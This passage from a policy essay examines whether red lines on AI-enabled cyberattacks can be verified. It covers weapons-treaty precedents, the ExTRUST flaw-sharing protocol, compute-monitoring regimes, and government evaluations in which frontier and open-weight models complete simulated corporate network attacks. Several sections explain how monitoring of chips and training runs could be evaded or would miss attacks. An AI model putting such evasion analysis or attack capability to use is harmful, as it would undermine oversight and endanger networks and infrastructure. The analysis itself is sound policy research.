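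An inspector who examined Volt Typhoon's access would have found valid passwords and legitimate software. Both a spy and a saboteur need to get in, stay hidden and learn how the network works. They differ in whether someone has ordered them to disrupt it, and that order may not have been given yet. An effects rule would forbid only the disruption, so Volt Typhoon could have stayed for another five years without breaking it. States could also forbid the access, but they would then give up a form of espionage that all the major powers practise.

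Inspecting a state's own arsenal is no easier. Many attacks depend on an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. An inspector can count a missile without disabling it, but an inspector who learns which flaw an exploit uses can tell the software's maker, who can then fix it. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) point out in *ExTRUST* that disclosure makes the flaw worthless to everyone else who was holding it. The inspector's government could also keep the flaw secret and use it themselves.

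Patches take time to spread, so disclosure can also be dangerous. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Hackers then leaked the exploit, and in May the WannaCry malware used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals that had not installed the patch. An inspection system that leaked exploits could cause the damage that a red line is supposed to prevent.

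### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a ban on tools that also have peaceful uses. It has been in force since 1975 and bans biological agents in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An anthrax culture that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be illegal in a weapons plant. The convention has no verification measures, and Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, judge that states have not been able to monitor compliance adequately.

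The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it without access to the site. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

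Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk without catching cheats. This closely matches the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. But Daley notes that governments also disagreed over export controls, a trade dispute that better inspection technology would not have settled.

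The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, a permanent organisation in The Hague and a long annex on how to take and analyse samples. Reinhold and Reuter report that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. But inspections did not end cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

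Vaynman and Volpe's grid does not fully explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. They class chemical technology as having few uses because armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units. But by their own account, armies did the same with biological weapons, and both industries have many civilian customers.

The difference is partly physical. A useful chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, which inspectors can check against a factory's records, while a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample. Cyber tools are more like bacteria because anyone can copy a file in seconds. The rest of the difference is political. Chemical companies pressed for inspection rules that protected their trade secrets, and governments accepted them. Vaynman also points to politics in her more recent *Enemies in Agreement*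 (2026). According to the New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

Governments are still trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. AI could search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for suspicious patterns, but someone would probably still have to visit a suspect laboratory to learn what its fermenters were for. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the working group on strengthening the convention that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological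 weapons* (2026).

### How much certainty is enough?

No inspection system catches everything, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

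Suppose seismologists had narrowed a year's tremors to ten suspicious events, one of which was a secret test. Three inspections would have had a 30 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 70 percent chance. Whether 30 percent is adequate depends on how much the cheater fears exposure and how much damage one secret test would do.

Opponents of an agreement can always demand more certainty. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban pointed out that an explosion could be muffled in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but it was hard to carry out and might have left other traces. Supporters emphasised those difficulties, while opponents treated any remaining chance of evasion as enough reason to reject the ban.

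Like opponents of the nuclear test ban, sceptics of a cyber treaty can always argue that a violation might go undetected, because there will always be a server that nobody has inspected. Their case is stronger, at least against a rule that bans capabilities, because a single undetected attack tool might black out a region, whereas one undetected nuclear test would hardly have changed the balance of power.

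### Leaving the tools alone

States could avoid much of the difficulty of inspecting tools by regulating behaviour that other states can observe. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* recommends rules about behaviour and outcomes, since technology keeps changing and there is no agreed definition of a cyber weapon. Some tools become weapons only when used in a particular way.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, whose work the Stimson study cites, made a fuller case for this approach in 2018. She argues that nuclear treaties had to limit the weapons themselves because a single strike would do irreparable harm, though its source would be fairly clear. Cyberattacks usually do less lasting damage and are harder to attribute, so she thinks a treaty should restrict their use and focus verification on what happens after an attack. She adds that rules about conduct remain relevant even when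 weapons change enormously, as the Hague Conventions' bans on poison and asphyxiating gases have.

Her distinction between use and possession removes most of the need for inspectors, but the victim still faces all the problems of attribution. Her reading of the biological weapons treaty is less convincing. She cites it, along with the chemical weapons treaty, as evidence that strict monitoring has mostly overcome the dual-use problem, but the biological treaty has no such monitoring, and the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years despite it.

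*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a CNAS report by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, also favours limits on particular uses and considers a ban on all military AI infeasible. Its historical examples show that such limits can fail even when everyone can see the violations. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held, but attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime because states expected to gain more than they lost by breaking the limits.

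A harsher view comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI does not suit the "count-and-cap" approach, in which inspectors count weapons and check the total against a limit. In one day, the same model might do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help a protein designer, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this argument.

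This objection, like Borghard and Lonergan's point that states cannot count virtual weapons, is a much stronger argument against a capability rule than against an effects rule. Dodge and Hochberg also make a broader objection: they expect China to cheat while American courts hold the United States to its promises, and they compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty. But other governments knew about those violations and chose not to act, so better inspections would not have helped.

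### Comparing secrets without showing them

ExTRUST, the system that Reinhold and colleagues designed, takes on a smaller task than verifying a ban. It would let rival states find out which software flaws they both hold without revealing the others. A state has less reason to keep a flaw that a rival also knows about, since the rival can use it too and may already have protected itself. The system works as follows:

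1. Each state describes every flaw in a standard form, giving the type of weakness, the software it affects and the name of the vulnerable function. Two states with the same flaw should produce the same description.
2. Each state's computer converts the descriptions into fixed-length codes. It then adds random dummy entries until all the lists are equally long, which hides how many flaws each state has.
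3. The state attaches two random keys to each entry. One means "only we have this" and the other means "someone else has this too".
4. The states' computers carry out a joint calculation on encrypted data, so that no state can read another's entries. For every entry, the calculation releases one of the two keys.
5. All the participants see the released keys, but only the state that created a key knows what it means. That state learns that someone else holds the flaw, though not who, and can report it to the software's maker for repair.

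Reinhold and colleagues first built a simpler version in which states posted their codes to a shared ledger. Its serious weakness was that a state could guess likely descriptions, convert them into codes on its own machines and look for matches without anyone noticing. The joint calculation prevents this but requires the states to cooperate each time. In a simulation, the joint calculation took about 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 flaws each, and 492 minutes, or about eight hours, for fifteen states with 1,000 flaws each.

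No governments are known to have tried ExTRUST with one another. Experts in two countries might describe the same flaw differently and miss the match. More seriously, a state can leave its best exploits off the list, and the other participants would not know. ExTRUST could therefore help willing states shrink their stockpiles, but it could not show that any state had obeyed a limit.

AI might make the system more useful, because models that search the same popular software are likely to find many of the same flaws. But AI would also help states replace the flaws they give up. Dodge and Hochberg note that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Reinhold and colleagues envisage running the comparison daily or weekly, which might be often enough to keep up, though each state would still decide which flaws to enter.

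## What monitoring AI chips and models could show

Large collections of AI chips are harder to hide than software flaws, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. The sceptics' fourth premise is that monitoring AI chips and models cannot replace the inspections that states would refuse.

### Why verifiers start with compute

Compute is the processing power used to train an AI model or to run the finished model, which is called inference. Leading developers train their models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. Daley points out that these clusters also need power, cooling and fast connections, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A large training run can last for months, so a monitor could notice it before the model exists, but would get no such warning of malicious software.

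*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper by Sulmeyer (2026), argues that cyber operations have rarely had strategic effects because attackers could not predict the results, had to work within complex classification rules and, above all, lacked experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents mainly to relieve the shortage of experts. Attackers might then depend on chips for work that once required experts, and governments could monitor those chips.

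Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, partly support this idea. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the compute an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. An agent uses millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on a task that would take the human an hour, and billions on one that would take a week.

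But those tokens are cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models. No government could ration tokens this cheap. Training a capable model still takes a great deal of compute, and verifiers have concentrated on training.

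### How a monitoring regime would work

The most detailed design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They split the job in two: checking that declared uses of large clusters were what their owners said, and checking that nobody was using large clusters without declaring it. Their design covers only activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe many of the same methods. Put together, a regime might work like this:

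1. Each state declares its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Monitors also follow new chips from the factories, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres.
2. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did.
3. Verifiers rerun a sample of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
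4. They add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. If too little time is unaccounted for to train a forbidden model, the data centre passes.
5. If the agreement also requires safety tests, the verifiers run them in a protected area of a chip, which accepts only code that both sides have approved and keeps the model secret.
6. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies provide separate evidence, including on sites that nobody declared.

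Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six layers. They think any one layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | What it would contribute | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but resisting a hostile state needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | A comparison of actual traffic with declared work | Needs suitable devices and new methods of analysis |
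| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much work the chips did | Needs research, tamper-proof equipment and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Could start soon, but depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon, but people may lie successfully |
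| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | Exists already, but is hard for third parties to check |

The human layers and physical inspections could therefore come first. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the other methods need years of research. One of the more promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research improves them. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry build test sites for this hardware and a fully verifiable data centre.

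AI companies have begun to disclose some of the relevant information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that every leading company log each job its chips perform and let auditors check the log. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

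### The compute behind one attack

An error of 6 percent might be tolerable when the forbidden act is a huge training run, but a cyberattack uses far less compute, as AISI's tests show. The institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about twenty machines in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The attacker starts with access to the network and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), must then steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

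AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what Mythos could do to a small, weakly protected company but is much weaker evidence of what it could do to a well-defended power company.

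Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI does. Its open-weight model Kimi K3 finished the same simulation once in ten attempts, within the same budget, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the American government's counterpart to AISI.) The model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter per token. An attempt that uses the whole budget therefore takes:

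2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations uses about five million times as much computation as one attempt at the simulation. AISI found that no model it tested could finish the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens, and the training run is sixteen million times larger than an attempt with that budget. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the training run is still nearly half a million times larger than all ten combined. The rule of thumb omits some of the computation needed to process long texts. Including it could multiply the computation for an attack several times, but would not make up a difference this large.

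The hardware needed to run the model is also modest. Kimi K3 stores its parameters at about four bits each, so it takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. That is too large for a laptop, but it fits on a single server with several high-end AI chips. Baker and colleagues' regime would not cover such a server.

An attack would not stand out inside a monitored data centre either. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and its register accounts for 95 percent of their time over 30 days. The other 5 percent comes to 360,000 chip-hours, or at most 1.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1 percent of a 10^26-operation training run, so the verifiers could reasonably conclude that nobody had secretly trained a model of that size. But the unaccounted-for computing would still be enough for more than 60,000 attempts at AISI's simulated attack.

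Even a perfect register would not show whether an agent was attacking a utility or testing its defences. To find out, a monitor would have to read the agent's instructions and know who owned the target network.

### Which rules it could serve

Compute monitoring is almost no help with a red line defined by a cyberattack's effects. Chip records cannot show that an attack caused a blackout or which state ordered the attack. An AI provider's logs can help with both, as they did in the campaign that Anthropic detected, because they contain the attackers' instructions, which chip records do not.

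Monitoring chips would be little more help in verifying a rule that requires human control. An officer's approval happens in the software around the model or in a conversation, and the chips do the same work whether or not the officer approves.

Monitoring fits a capability rule best, because someone has to train a capable model before anyone can use it. A regime could detect large training runs and require tests of the resulting models. Monitoring might also help enforce a rule against releasing dangerous models. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's files inside one data centre and watching that centre closely.

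The sceptics' fourth premise therefore holds for the effects rule and the human-control rule, but only partly for the capability rule. This is awkward for supporters of a red line, because the effects rule is otherwise the easiest to judge.

### Capable models from smaller training runs

Monitoring helps a capability rule only if dangerous models need large training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A treaty that covered only larger runs would have missed them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) says the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and calls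 this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

The disclosure does not show that training runs have become too small to detect, since a run of 10^25 operations is still half a million times larger than the simulated attack. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos may have used more. But a lower threshold would bring many more data centres under inspection, and it would have to keep falling as developers learned to do more with less compute. Scher and Thiergart warn that several modest clusters can share one training run, so monitors may have to watch fairly small sites as well. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so others probably hold many of the chips.

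Developers could set limits on something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's own figures, but he points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving problems. Some of a model's hacking skill probably comes from that stage, so a limit on loss could miss it.

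### Models that anyone can download

A developer can pass every inspection during training and then publish the model's weights. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with advanced open-weight models and finds that these models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. He argues that governments should focus more on what Chinese models can do than on how far they trail American ones.

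AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came out in July 2026, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was clearly weaker than the best American models, reaching step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while they reached step 28.5. It also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

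Open release is easy to verify, since anyone can see that a company has put a model online, but no punishment can undo it. Remler recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, each weeks or months late. Quicker assessments couldn't prevent a release, but they would give defenders more time to prepare.

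### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Inspectors who check compliance also learn secrets, and Daley argues that with AI this problem can make itself worse. His test case is a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Both could keep building models, but neither would be surprised by the other's large training runs.

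Even this would reveal a lot. Routine reports could show over time how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Better analysis might catch more cheating, but it would also extract more secrets from the same data. Fearing that exposure, the inspected state would hand over less. The other side would then be less sure of compliance, and opponents of the agreement there could use that doubt to demand more access, which would make the inspected state more fearful.

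Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at missile factories under the 1987 treaty did something similar. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that a whole regime could do the same against a hostile state. Filterability also could not control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

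Limiting what a monitoring device reports works better for verifying a limit on training than a ban on attacks. A device could in principle report only whether a training run had exceeded an agreed number of operations. To identify an attack, the monitor would need to know what the agent was told to do and against whom, which is information a military or a company wants to hide.

### Partial replies

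Governments could test models before release without counting chips, but a model's score depends heavily on the test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. It also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed, involving computers that control industrial equipment. A certificate for the first version would soon have been out of date. Results also depend on the token budget. One recent model could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a human about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about four hours when it had 50 million. A treaty would have to specify the budget and require new tests after significant updates.

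States could also require every company that hosts AI models to monitor for attacks, as Anthropic did, but this would miss attackers who run models on their own machines.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check who their customers are. Remler wants the Commerce Department to set standards for how cloud companies test models from developers they have no reason to trust. The United States has also tightened control over who may rent large amounts of computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS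 (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

The rule could slow the training of large Chinese models, but it would hardly affect an attack that needs one server for a short time. The United States also imposes it without Beijing's agreement and offers no assurance about American conduct in return.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, explains why controls of this kind tend to weaken. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and methods make it cheaper to reproduce, so more people find it worth acquiring. Export controls and cloud rules raise the cost again, which delays the capability's spread but may not contain it permanently.

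Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $100 million today, the cost falls to a third each year, and a criminal group would pay up to $1 million. The group can afford it in about four years and two months. A control that doubles the cost delays the group by less than eight months. If the cost fell to a tenth each year, the same control would delay the group by less than four months.

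Sytsma recommends using the time to develop safeguards and defences, focusing on what else an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability. To attack a power grid, for example, an attacker also needs a way into the utility's network and knowledge of its equipment. AISI gave the models a way in for its simulations, but a real attacker would have to find one. Prompt security updates and strict access controls make that harder, whichever model the attacker uses. An earlier RAND study, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), also urges governments to make critical infrastructure more resilient and to use AI to defend it. Governments can do both without a rival's consent.
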